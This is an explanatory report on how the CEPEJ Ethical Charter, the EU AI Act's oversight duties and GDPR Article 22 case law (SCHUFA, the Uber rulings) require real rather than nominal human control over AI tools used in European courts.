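# Human control over AI in European courts under the CEPEJ Charter and the EU AI Act

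## The two texts, the courts they address and the tools in use

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) in courts means that a person, normally a judge, stays in charge of a decision that software has helped to prepare. Two European texts require it. The European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems, which a body of the Council of Europe adopted in December 2018, lists "under user control" as its fifth principle. The AI Act, a European Union law of 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. The texts differ in legal force and do not cover all the same courts. A judge in Madrid has to consider both, while a judge in Zurich is mainly concerned with the Charter.

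### The Council of Europe, the EU and their texts

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. According to its web page *Do not get confused*, it was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states. The European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it belong to the Council of Europe. Its *Member States* page lists all 27 EU countries as members. In the other nineteen member states, including Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, the Charter addresses the courts but EU law does not bind them.

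The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, known by its French initials as CEPEJ, wrote the Charter. It is unrelated to the European Commission in Brussels. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set it up at the end of 2002, on the initiative of justice ministers who had met in London two years earlier (Oberto, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*). Its working groups evaluate national court systems and write guidance on delay, quality and technology.

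In a note presenting the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) said that AI tools can make justice more efficient and better, and that their use "deserves to be encouraged", provided it respects the Human Rights Convention and the Council's convention on personal data. It also warned that software sorting people into groups can expose existing discrimination and then make it worse, especially in criminal matters. The note addresses start-ups selling legal technology, public bodies that design or deploy tools, legislators and legal professionals.

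CEPEJ's five principles cover fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and user control, under which users are informed and remain in control of their choices. "User" here means both the justice professional who works with a tool and the litigant whose case it affects.

Oberto, who presides over one of CEPEJ's working groups, classifies the Charter as soft law. A court that ignores the Charter does not break a binding rule by doing so, but it may well breach the Human Rights Convention, on which the Charter is based. Any influence the Charter has comes through the guidance that CEPEJ and others have written since. CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI* lists an assessment tool for applying the Charter's principles (December 2023), guidelines on generative AI (December 2025) and a model technology curriculum for judges (June 2026). It also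 lists rules that national courts have written for themselves, such as the French Council of State's charter for the administrative courts.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is law in every member state without any national parliament having to pass a statute. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, closes with the standard formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

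### Providers, deployers and three ways to oversee

The Act assigns its duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definitions in Article 3 as amended. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, which here usually means a court or a justice administration. A public body can also be a provider, as when a justice ministry builds a drafting tool for its judges and puts it into service under its own name. Public bodies are responsible for most of the court tools CEPEJ has catalogued.

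High-risk systems are those in categories subject to the Act's strictest duties short of prohibition. Some court tools fall into these categories, and the obvious candidates are those that help a judge research the law or apply it to facts. Under the Act, human oversight means that people monitor a high-risk system and can disregard, override or stop it.

Oversight usually takes one of three forms:

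- **Approving each output.** Nothing takes effect until a person has accepted it, as when a judge reads a draft costs order, corrects it and signs. The common label is "human in the loop".
- **Monitoring and stepping in.** The software acts by itself while someone watches. A program might route incoming filings to the right chamber, with a registrar correcting the ones it misdirects. This is "human on the loop".
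- **Deciding whether to use the system at all.** A court president or ministry settles which tasks a tool may do and when to suspend it, and a judge may choose to leave it closed in a particular case. This is "human in command".

A court can have all three at once, and for some tools it should. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, without prescribing any one of the three.

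For judgments, it makes sense for the judge to approve each output, because the decision is the judge's to make. But automation bias can make that approval less careful. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text of the provision, defines this bias as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what a high-risk system produces. Aviation researchers documented the same habit in pilots long before the Act. If a judge has forty near-identical costs orders to approve in an afternoon and the first thirty drafts are correct, the thirty-first will probably get less attention than the first did, and requiring the judge's approval does not prevent that.

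### What courts use AI for

The newest figures come from CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), which its AI advisory board drafted and CEPEJ adopted in June. The board's public catalogue lists 176 tools, of which 51 were new in 2025. Most are in operation, though a significant number are still pilots.

| Category | New tools in 2025 | An example |
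|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 33 | StruKI (Germany) helps process legal aid applications and prepare costs orders in mass proceedings |
| Information and assistance | 25 | General chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot |
| Triage, allocation and workflow | 14 | LexNET (Spain) reads documents that lawyers submit and fills in the routing form |
| Anonymisation | 11 | A Spanish tool replaces names, places and identity codes with hyphens |
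| Document search | 9 | A database of the legal positions of Ukraine's Supreme Court |
| Recording, transcription and translation | 5 | Chat-TF (Switzerland) removes names from a query before an outside chatbot receives it |
| Online dispute resolution | 3 | Amica (Australia) suggests terms to separating couples |
| Prediction of outcomes | 2 | A Bulgarian model looks for patterns in past decisions and drafts judicial acts |

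Many tools fall under more than one heading, so the column adds up to 102. A decision support system, in the ordinary sense, gives a judge an assessment, a recommendation or a draft and leaves the decision to the judge. CEPEJ's category is a little wider and includes software that summarises texts, extracts data from applications or calculates scales for sentencing and compensation. The headings do not reliably show how directly a tool contributes to a judgment. For example, the Bulgarian model is in the smallest category but produces draft judicial acts.

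Oberto counted 92 AI systems in the same catalogue in October 2024. Part of the rise since then may come from how systems are recorded, since some countries list the modules of one large system separately and the catalogue includes general court digitalisation and a few tools from outside Europe. The change in the types of tools listed is easier to trust than the rise in their number. Earlier entries were mostly ordinary digitalisation, while the 2025 entries are largely generative AI (systems that write text) and language models that help with research and drafting.

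CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) reports the results of a survey from October 2025 that covered only generative AI. CEPEJ surveyed members of its European Cyberjustice Network, through which states share experience of court technology, and 33 of the 43 states it approached replied. Of the respondents, 46% confirmed that courts use generative AI. Among those, 74% named standard products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL, and 52% named tailored ones; respondents could name both. The uses mentioned most often were summarising documents and other editorial help. No respondent mentioned using it to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

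No whole number of states out of 33 comes to 46%, so the figure may count individual answers, with several from some states. The network can also report only the use it knows about. In its 2026 report, CEPEJ warns of "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial public tools inside the judiciary, which is hard to survey. For example, judges may paste pleadings into a chatbot even where the court administration has bought no AI tools.

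Much less is known about the tools' effects. The advisory board found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and no country that systematically collects data on what its tools do. The figures cover which tools courts have but not how often judges change what a tool proposes, which is more relevant to human control.

### When the Act's duties begin

The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU has postponed the stage that matters most for courts, the main duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before those duties were due to apply. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all behind schedule.

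| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems of the kinds used in courts |
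| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight do not yet bind any court. Until they do, human control depends on the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law and national procedure, with the CEPEJ Charter as guidance.

A high-risk system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which should include courts, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so a court could buy a tool in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply if another customer had the same model in 2027. Since many of the tools in CEPEJ's catalogue are already running, 2030 may be the effective date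 for a good share of those that count as high-risk. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant design change.

The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and so already applies to a court whose clerks summarise files with Copilot. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A court that runs a decent training course has probably complied, even if the judges who attended cannot spot an invented citation. Article 14, which the Omnibus did not change, is more demanding. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand what it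 can and cannot do.

Three smaller changes concern courts:

- **Supervision.** The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained sole charge of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The amended Article 75 makes an exception for high-risk systems in the administration of justice, so in that group national authorities keep the supervision of court tools.
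- **Impact assessment.** Before using a high-risk system, a court must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It may now refer to, or copy from, the assessment it has already made under data protection law, which saves work but makes it easier to file an old document under a new title.
- **Guidance.** The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must cover Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. Courts, which will mostly be deployers, have reason to wait for them.

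CEPEJ's advisory board has received no reports of a fully automated decision-making process without any human supervision. But a judge's signature is not enough to establish human control, because a judge can sign a draft without comparing it with the file, and the signature looks the same either way. If a signature were enough, European courts would already have human control and could ignore most of both texts. Nominal sign-off is approval by a person who is formally responsible but does not examine the output. Meaningful human involvement requires a person who has the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the outcome, and who actually considers it.

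## What the Charter means by user control, and how to check a tool against it

The fifth principle of CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), on user control, is four short paragraphs long. A court checking whether a tool leaves its users in control has to start from the wording of those paragraphs, which is loose in places and dated in others. CEPEJ later added a questionnaire to help courts apply the Charter's principles, but it omits some of what the four paragraphs require.

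### The four paragraphs

Under the first paragraph, AI tools must increase users' autonomy, not restrict it. The natural test is to compare what a person could do before they had the tool with what they can do now. A better case-law search engine passes easily. A drafting tool that offers a judge three standard outcomes and no free-text field would fail, even if the outcomes are sensible.

Whoever owns the software can also restrict users' autonomy later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions* (Contini, 2020) describes how this happened in Italy, where the law lets judges decide whether to publish their judgments. In March 2018 the Ministry of Justice, which owns the courts' software, switched off the function for uploading judgments to the national database without consulting anyone. It did not restore the function until July. Judges still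 had the legal power to publish during those four months, but they could not use it.

Under the second paragraph, justice professionals should be able "at any moment" to review the judicial decisions and data behind a result, and they should be free to depart from it because of the specific features of a case. Each of these powers is of little use without the other. For example, a judge who may reject a suggested sum but cannot see which past awards produced it has little basis for preferring another figure.

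The wording on freedom is qualified. Professionals are "not to be necessarily bound", and the third paragraph entitles users to know whether a tool's solutions are binding, so CEPEJ evidently thought some might be. CEPEJ may have had online dispute resolution in mind, since the Charter allows litigants to consent to a fully automated procedure if state courts can review the outcome.

The rest of the third paragraph says that litigants must be told of any AI processing of their case and may object to it. The fourth calls for computer literacy programmes and for debates involving justice professionals whenever a court introduces an AI-based system. These debates are the only part of the principle that gives judges a say in whether their court adopts a tool.

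### What "prescriptive" means

The principle's full title begins with "preclude a prescriptive approach". The Charter does not define "prescriptive" in its glossary, but the background study in its first appendix makes the meaning fairly clear. The French judge Xavier Ronsin and the computer scientist Vasileios Lampos, who prepared the study, feared that statistical tools could become "almost prescriptive", with the average of other courts' awards starting to work as a rule that no legislature had enacted. They had no such objection to tables of typical awards, known as scales, if these only inform judges about current practice.

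An output can be prescriptive without being binding. This can happen when a court administration makes judges explain why they departed from the statistical trend. Ronsin and Lampos asked whether in France this would be "tantamount to removing them from office", since a French judge's duty is to apply the law and a trend is not law. It can also happen without such a rule, because a judge who releases a defendant against the software's prediction takes on more responsibility if the defendant reoffends. Ronsin and Lampos expect judges to be most reluctant to take on that responsibility where they face re-election or weakly regulated disciplinary proceedings. They also warn that, where judicial independence is fragile, the executive might monitor judges who depart from the norm.

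A reviewer can check whether a tool is prescriptive by looking at what happens to a judge who ignores it. The judge may have to fill in an extra form, or the court president may receive a monthly count of rejected drafts. Either would be evidence that the tool is prescriptive, even if its manual describes every output as a suggestion.

### Reviewing the data behind a result

The tools of 2018 were easier to review than today's. The study's main example is a University College London model, built on 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, that predicted outcomes with 79% accuracy. The model gave weights to groups of words, and a reader could see both the words and the weights. The study suggested letting judges explore these correlations, remove false ones and try other terms, which would have been laborious but possible.

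A judge cannot trace a sentence written by a large language model back to particular past decisions, because the model generates each sentence using billions of numerical weights. Some tools first retrieve documents and then have the model write from them, so a judge can at least check that the documents exist and support the draft. The judge still cannot see why the model produced one argument rather than another, and asking it for an explanation only produces more generated text. Read literally, the second paragraph probably rules out every drafting tool built on such a model, though courts are very unlikely to understand it that way now.

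Contini, who contributed to the Charter's study, suggests a more workable test, which is whether the user can check the output against the input. Speech recognition is as opaque as other AI, but Italian judges use it for hearing records without trouble because they can compare the text on screen with what they have just dictated. Many add a second screen so that the parties can check the text too. Judges cannot check a score for the risk of reoffending in this way.

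The test also sorts the uses of language models fairly well. A judge can check an anonymised judgment or a list of citations against a source. Checking a summary of a 400-page file means reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A suggested amount of damages has no source text to check it against, so the judge has to work out the figure independently. Contini adds that AI silently moves accountability from developers to users, so a judge who cannot check an output is still answerable for it.

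### Choices that designers make

The Charter's fifth principle puts users in control of their choices, but a footnote to the first principle seems to contradict this. The first principle favours "ethical-by-design" tools, and the footnote explains that designers make the ethical choice in advance, so that it is "not left to the user".

The two are consistent if the footnote covers only the built-in rules against violating fundamental rights that the sentence after it describes. If designers keep ethnicity out of a model, a judge should not be able to add it back, and this does not reduce judicial independence.

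However, few design choices are that clear-cut. Designers also decide which features of a case count, how much weight each has and what appears first on the screen. In Contini's view, users of such software receive a "pre-packed" interpretation of the law, which they find harder to question than a statute because the software enforces it automatically. Contini's plainest example, which involves no AI, is an official British form for divorce finances. A faulty formula in the form miscalculated net assets in 3,638 proceedings between 2011 and 2015. The parties, their lawyers and the judges were all free to check the sums, but the error went unnoticed for months because people do not expect to find one in an official form.

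So the footnote is safe only where judges help design the tool. The Charter's third principle encourages this by recommending that designers draw widely on the expertise of judges, prosecutors and lawyers. A court assessing a tool should find out who set its weights and criteria, whether they are written down where judges can read them, and whether the court can have them changed.

### How the Charter grades uses

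Appendix II of the Charter sorts uses of AI into four grades.

| Grade | Uses |
|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Case-law search; chatbots and templates that help people find the law; analysis of court activity and resources |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Scales of typical awards in civil disputes; support for alternatives to trial; online dispute resolution; locating where offences occur |
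| Only after further scientific study | Profiling judges; anticipating court decisions |
| With the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal matters; the "quantity-based norm" |

Criminal profiling is in the last grade largely because of COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind the tool replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

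A quantity-based norm means showing each judge what all the other judges have decided and "claiming to lock his future choice" into that mass of precedents. CEPEJ rejects it mainly because a large number of decisions cannot add to the law or replace it. The background study's objections are more practical. Counting decisions ignores the hierarchy of courts, since a supreme court ruling becomes one entry among thousands. An average also hides causes, since awards may be higher in one region for reasons unrelated to its judges. And once judges follow a scale built from past decisions, their new decisions feed back into it, until it reflects only its own influence.

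France had already tried something similar in 2017, when the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested software that analysed past awards to reduce excessive variation between courts. The courts, the justice ministry and the company debated the results, and the conclusion was that the tested version added nothing to the judges' work. It had treated words that merely occurred in judgments as the reasons for the decisions.

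That test had a fair aim, though. Two people with the same injury should not receive very different sums because they appeared in different courtrooms, and the study calls scales "a powerful tool for harmonising case-law". The same software can therefore belong in the second grade or the fourth, depending on how the court uses it. It provides information if it tells a judge that the median award for a certain kind of dismissal is eight months' pay. A template that fills in eight months and requires reasons for any other figure comes close to a quantity-based norm, even though the judge can type a different number.

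The grades also do not cover generative AI that drafts judgments, or software that allocates cases to judges. Radu (2026), in *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications*, counts 43 tools for triage, allocation and workflow among the 176 in CEPEJ's catalogue, which Radu helped to create. A court can apply the grades to many of these 43 tools only by analogy.

### The Assessment Tool

The 2018 Charter ended with a one-page self-check with a single scale for each principle, which CEPEJ described as "by no means" a certification. CEPEJ has replaced this self-check with its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023), which has 29 questions and a list of 14 risks. The tool is for people who buy software for courts or supervise its development, such as court administrators and IT or project managers. A supplier can also fill it in as part of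 a bid. CEPEJ designed it for use before a court buys or builds a system, and a court can repeat the assessment when the system is updated. CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group discuss the completed form. The judges who will work with the system need not see the form unless they belong to that group.

Nine of the 14 risks relate to fundamental rights and two to user control. The first user control risk is misuse, which means using a system for a purpose other than the one envisaged when it was trained. For example, a clerk would be misusing a tool built to summarise civil pleadings if they ran a criminal file through it. This is more likely if nobody has explained what the tool is for.

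The second is forced use. CEPEJ traces it to the way a system is built into the judicial process, combined with an opt-out that is missing or hard to reach. For example, a judge might be unable to close a file in a case-management system without first generating an AI draft, and so would have to use AI even though nobody had ordered it.

Question 8 is the only one that deals directly with forced use. The respondent states whether a human alternative exists, whether users must opt out of the AI to reach it, and what the court does to make opting out easier. The question applies only to decision support, online dispute resolution, e-filing and information services. Answering that there is no human alternative does not trigger the warning "you should reconsider deploying this AI system", although bad answers at several other points do.

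Question 9 is whether the system can systematically provide justified legal grounds. If it cannot and it is meant to help judges, the court should check that the judges have been told about this limitation. If it cannot and it makes decisions itself, the court should reconsider deploying it. Language models have made this question less useful because they can write fluent legal grounds for almost any result, so a respondent could tick "yes" in good faith. It would be better to have a lawyer check a sample of the grounds.

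The section on user control consists of questions 25 to 29:

- **Question 25:** whether users receive a clear indication that an AI system is in use.
- **Question 26:** whether the system is likely to give erroneous or misleading results and, if so, what the court will do about it.
- **Question 27:** whether users have easily accessible documentation.
- **Question 28:** whether they have training or awareness materials, and on which topics.
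- **Question 29:** whether any of the training is specific to this system.

These questions are reasonable, but they are mostly about informing users. None of the 29 questions is about whether a judge may reject what the system proposes, although that freedom is the core of the principle's second paragraph. The table compares the principle with the form and lists what a court would still need to find out.

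| The fifth principle | Related questions | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy increased, not restricted | 8, for some categories | Can a judge finish the case without the tool? |
| Review of the decisions and data behind a result | 22 to 24, on auditable data, clear criteria and readable records | Can the judge see the basis of this particular result, or only an auditor? |
| Freedom to depart from the result | None | What does a judge have to do, or explain, after rejecting an output? |
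| Notice and objection for litigants | 8 and 25, in part | Does "user" in the answer mean the judge or the litigant? |
| Literacy and debate | 27 to 29, on literacy only | Did judges discuss the tool before the court adopted it? |

The revised version, CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), rewords questions 10 and 21 but leaves the user-control section unchanged.

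### Italy's form for GIADA 2

Four countries tried the form in 2024, and Quiniou (2025) summarises the results in *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems*. Spain and Estonia assessed transcription tools, France assessed a tool that removes names from judgments, and Italy assessed GIADA 2, which assigns criminal trials to judges. All four systems were already running or being introduced. None was a decision-support tool, so the trials did not show how well the form works for the tools that matter most for user control. Quiniou recommends trying it on them.

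GIADA 2 has been in use in Rome since November 2018, according to the Tribunale di Roma's *Il nuovo applicativo per l'assegnazione dei processi al dibattimento penale*. *Automatic Criminal Trials Assignment Tool* (Marinai, 2023) explains the steps from the point of view of a presiding judge in Livorno. A prosecutor or preliminary judge requests a hearing. The software takes the case details from the criminal register, adds up points for complexity and places the case in a weight class. It then assigns the case by rotation, so a judge who receives a case in one class gets no more in that class until every eligible colleague has had one. Finally, it picks a hearing date, which is between 45 and 120 days ahead if the defendant is in custody.

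The Milan bar (Ordine degli Avvocati di Milano) has published the points in a list called *Parametri*. A case gets one point for each defendant, one more for each defendant in custody, one for each charge and one for each civil party. It gets four more for each alleged mafia-type or drug-trafficking association, and loses one if the court has heard evidence in advance of the trial. A case with two defendants, one of them in custody, three charges and one civil party therefore scores seven. Under the thresholds in Marinai's slides, it would fall in the middle of three classes.

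This looks like arithmetic with fixed weights rather than machine learning. Yet the respondent confirmed on Italy's form that a multidisciplinary team had carried out the system's "AI training" using only official data. The respondent may have taken "training" to mean setting the parameters.

On the completed form, the answer to question 25 is "No", which means users get no clear indication that an AI system is in use. The answer to question 26 is also "No", which means erroneous or misleading results are unlikely. Either answer could have been ticked by mistake, but the other ticks match Quiniou's summary of the form, including those for the FAQ, the user guide and the practice test. The summary omits both answers.

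The first "No" is hard to interpret because the form does not specify which users it means. Prosecutors and preliminary judges enter their requests in GIADA 2 themselves, so they almost certainly know they are using it, though the screen may not label it as AI. The answer is more serious if it refers to defendants, who never see the screen, although in Milan their lawyers can look up the criteria. In either case, the form's instructions are to provide the missing indication before deployment, but by 2024 the Rome court had been using the system for about six years.

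The second "No" is plausible for a program that adds up points, but the British divorce form also only did sums and still made errors. GIADA 2 can go wrong if a clerk enters the wrong number of charges, or if the weights do not match the difficulty of cases. Marinai calls correct parameters essential and recommends a thorough study before setting them. The Spanish and French respondents were more forthcoming about errors, and France had built a check that alerts staff to cases where its tool is less reliable.

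Question 8 is blank, since it does not apply to triage. But use of GIADA 2 is mandatory by design. According to Marinai, it distributes cases without any discretion for the head of the court. This protects the defendant, because a president who could override the rotation could steer a sensitive trial to a chosen judge. Human control comes earlier, when people set the weights. In Rome the court president configures them, and Federici, in *La pesatura dei fascicoli per il dibattimento*, adds that the points follow court tables approved by the competent bodies. The form has no question about this kind of control, so it omits the most important fact about who controls GIADA 2.

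The form did reveal some real gaps. Italy had appointed no human rights officer for the system, and the training materials left out bias, ethics and human rights. Only the judicial institution's own team and the supplier had audited the system for bias, and they found none. A reader could quickly draw up a useful list of repairs from the form.

But nobody has to read the completed form, and nobody checks the answers. The respondent ticked that the system's purpose and context were clearly defined, then left the spaces for describing them blank. The participants also told Quiniou that triage is inherently less risky than decision support, which is true of many triage tools. Contini points out, however, that in civil-law countries assigning cases is a judicial prerogative, not just an administrative task. In a later study of Italian courts, Contini (2026) finds that technology choices presented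 as administrative still affect the quality of judicial work and the conditions of the defence. An administration completing the form for a tool it chose is unlikely to raise that objection.

CEPEJ commissioned a feasibility study on outside certification of AI tools, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (2020), whose terms of reference included whether CEPEJ could itself become a certifying authority. The follow-up plan that Radu describes instead consisted of the questionnaire, pilot projects, an advisory board, the catalogue and training. Certification would be independent, but Contini doubts that a certificate would stay accurate, because the system changes after it is certified. Contini had self-learning software in mind. Most language models do not learn while in use, but suppliers replace them often enough to cause the same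 problem. Radu advises repeating the evaluation throughout a tool's life, which for a court means filling in the form again whenever the supplier changes the model.

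## How law tells real participation from nominal sign-off

Writers on AI in courts often call for "meaningful human control", but the phrase appears in neither the Charter's fifth principle nor Article 14 of the AI Act. The two provisions also don't explain how to tell a judge who examined a draft from one who only signed it. The most developed test comes from data protection law, which has long had to distinguish human decisions from automated ones.

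### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013, arguing that people must keep such control over every individual attack. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) traces lawyers' interest in human oversight to the same debate. It cites a 2021 European Parliament report, according to which people must always have meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons so that someone is accountable for the loss of life. Courts raise a similar concern, because someone must be accountable for an eviction or a prison sentence.

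In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing. They apply both to the software together with the people and organisations around it.

Tracking means that the whole arrangement responds to the facts and to the reasons that ought to matter to the people in charge. Suppose a tool drafts eviction orders, and the law requires the court to consider whether children live in the home. If the tool has no field for children and the judge works only from the draft, the order is the same whether there are three children or none. The arrangement fails the condition even though a judge signs every order. It would pass if the judge routinely checked the file for children and changed the draft when there were any.

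Tracing requires that the result lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the same tool invents a precedent. The judge accepts responsibility for the order but believes the software checks its citations. The developer knows it does not, but sold it for writing letters and does not know a court uses it for judgments. Nobody in the chain has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the arrangement does not meet the tracing requirement.

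Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. GIADA 2, the Italian program that assigns criminal trials, could meet both because the court president sets its weights. That standard seems right for allocating cases, but it is too lenient for judgments, because a litigant has a right to a judge's decision on their own case. The legal test is closer to what courts need, since it depends on what a person did in the individual decision.

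### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it for it to apply.

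Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Courts could realistically rely only on legal authorisation, because a litigant has no contract with the court and a defendant's consent is rarely free.

Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities first issued in 2017, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, even though the word "solely", read literally, would let it escape the article by having a clerk click "approve". If someone routinely applies automated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the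 decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell organisations to record, in their data protection impact assessment, how far people take part and at what stage.

The timing of human review matters a good deal. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, distinguishes review before a decision from review afterwards. Where Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions, a person must review the output before it becomes a decision. Where an exception permits them, the affected person may ask for a review later. By the same logic, a right to appeal an automated first-instance order gives the litigant a chance to get a judge's decision but does not make the order one.

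Levitina mainly criticises the GDPR for setting no standard for the quality of the reviewer. A reviewer with full authority may still trust the software too much, distrust it without reason or add their own biases. Levitina wants organisations to set qualifications and performance standards for reviewers, and to assess the reviewers as well as the software. Courts can address the qualifications and standards through training, but assessing reviewers is harder, because a court president who grades judges on how diligently they review drafts comes close to supervising how they judge.

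Another weakness of Article 22 is that its protections stop applying entirely once a person genuinely takes part, which gives an organisation a reason to exaggerate that person's role. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the loose use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the "solely automated" category, and that the public may learn very little about what the people involved actually do.

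A review of more than a hundred studies found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks. This is a fair objection to defending human review purely as a way of catching errors. The objection is weaker in court, where the parties have a right to a judge even if the software is more accurate.

### SCHUFA: when an earlier step is the decision

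*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

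A German administrative court asked whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and nobody disputed this.
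3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that, when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit is therefore itself a decision, even though a bank formally decides afterwards. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

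Under the judgment, national law may still authorise such scores, but adding a person at the end of the process does not automatically make them lawful. If the bank's employee nearly always follows the score, the automated decision has already happened by the time the employee sees the application.

The Court did not examine what the bank's employees did, so the judgment does not set a standard for a good review. An earlier ruling from 2022 on air passenger records, which Corrêa and colleagues link with SCHUFA, is more helpful. In that case, the Court required staff to review each automated match individually, under clear and objective criteria, and to keep records so that others could check whether the process was lawful. If their review contradicted the automated result, they had to give preference to their review.

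Verfassungsblog points out that, under SCHUFA, the same score can be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive and only information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. The company producing the score has to inform people before it processes their data, but it may not know by then which the score will be. A company that supplies drafting software to courts would have the same problem, because it cannot know how carefully each judge will read the drafts.

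### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt directly with the quality of human review. It ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud.

The court of first instance accepted Uber's argument that people had reviewed the flags, but the Court of Appeal did not. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The finding covered three of the four drivers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard these drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or the authority to change the outcome.

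The drivers sought information about the decisions, which the GDPR guarantees where Article 22 applies. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver lost because it was not clear enough that Uber had been wrong to refuse that driver's request. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in the Ola case, the company had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

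These rulings do not bind courts outside the Netherlands, but they are useful because they required Uber to prove that its human review was real. Uber knew how its reviewers worked and the drivers did not, so Uber lost when it could not provide that proof. A court administration that relies on human review should expect to be asked for the same proof, and should have more evidence to offer than the signer's job title.

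The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR in a package that is separate from the AI omnibus already in law, though both are called the Digital Omnibus. At present, Turki explains, if a person could do the job equally well, that can count against a claim that automation is necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, it would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

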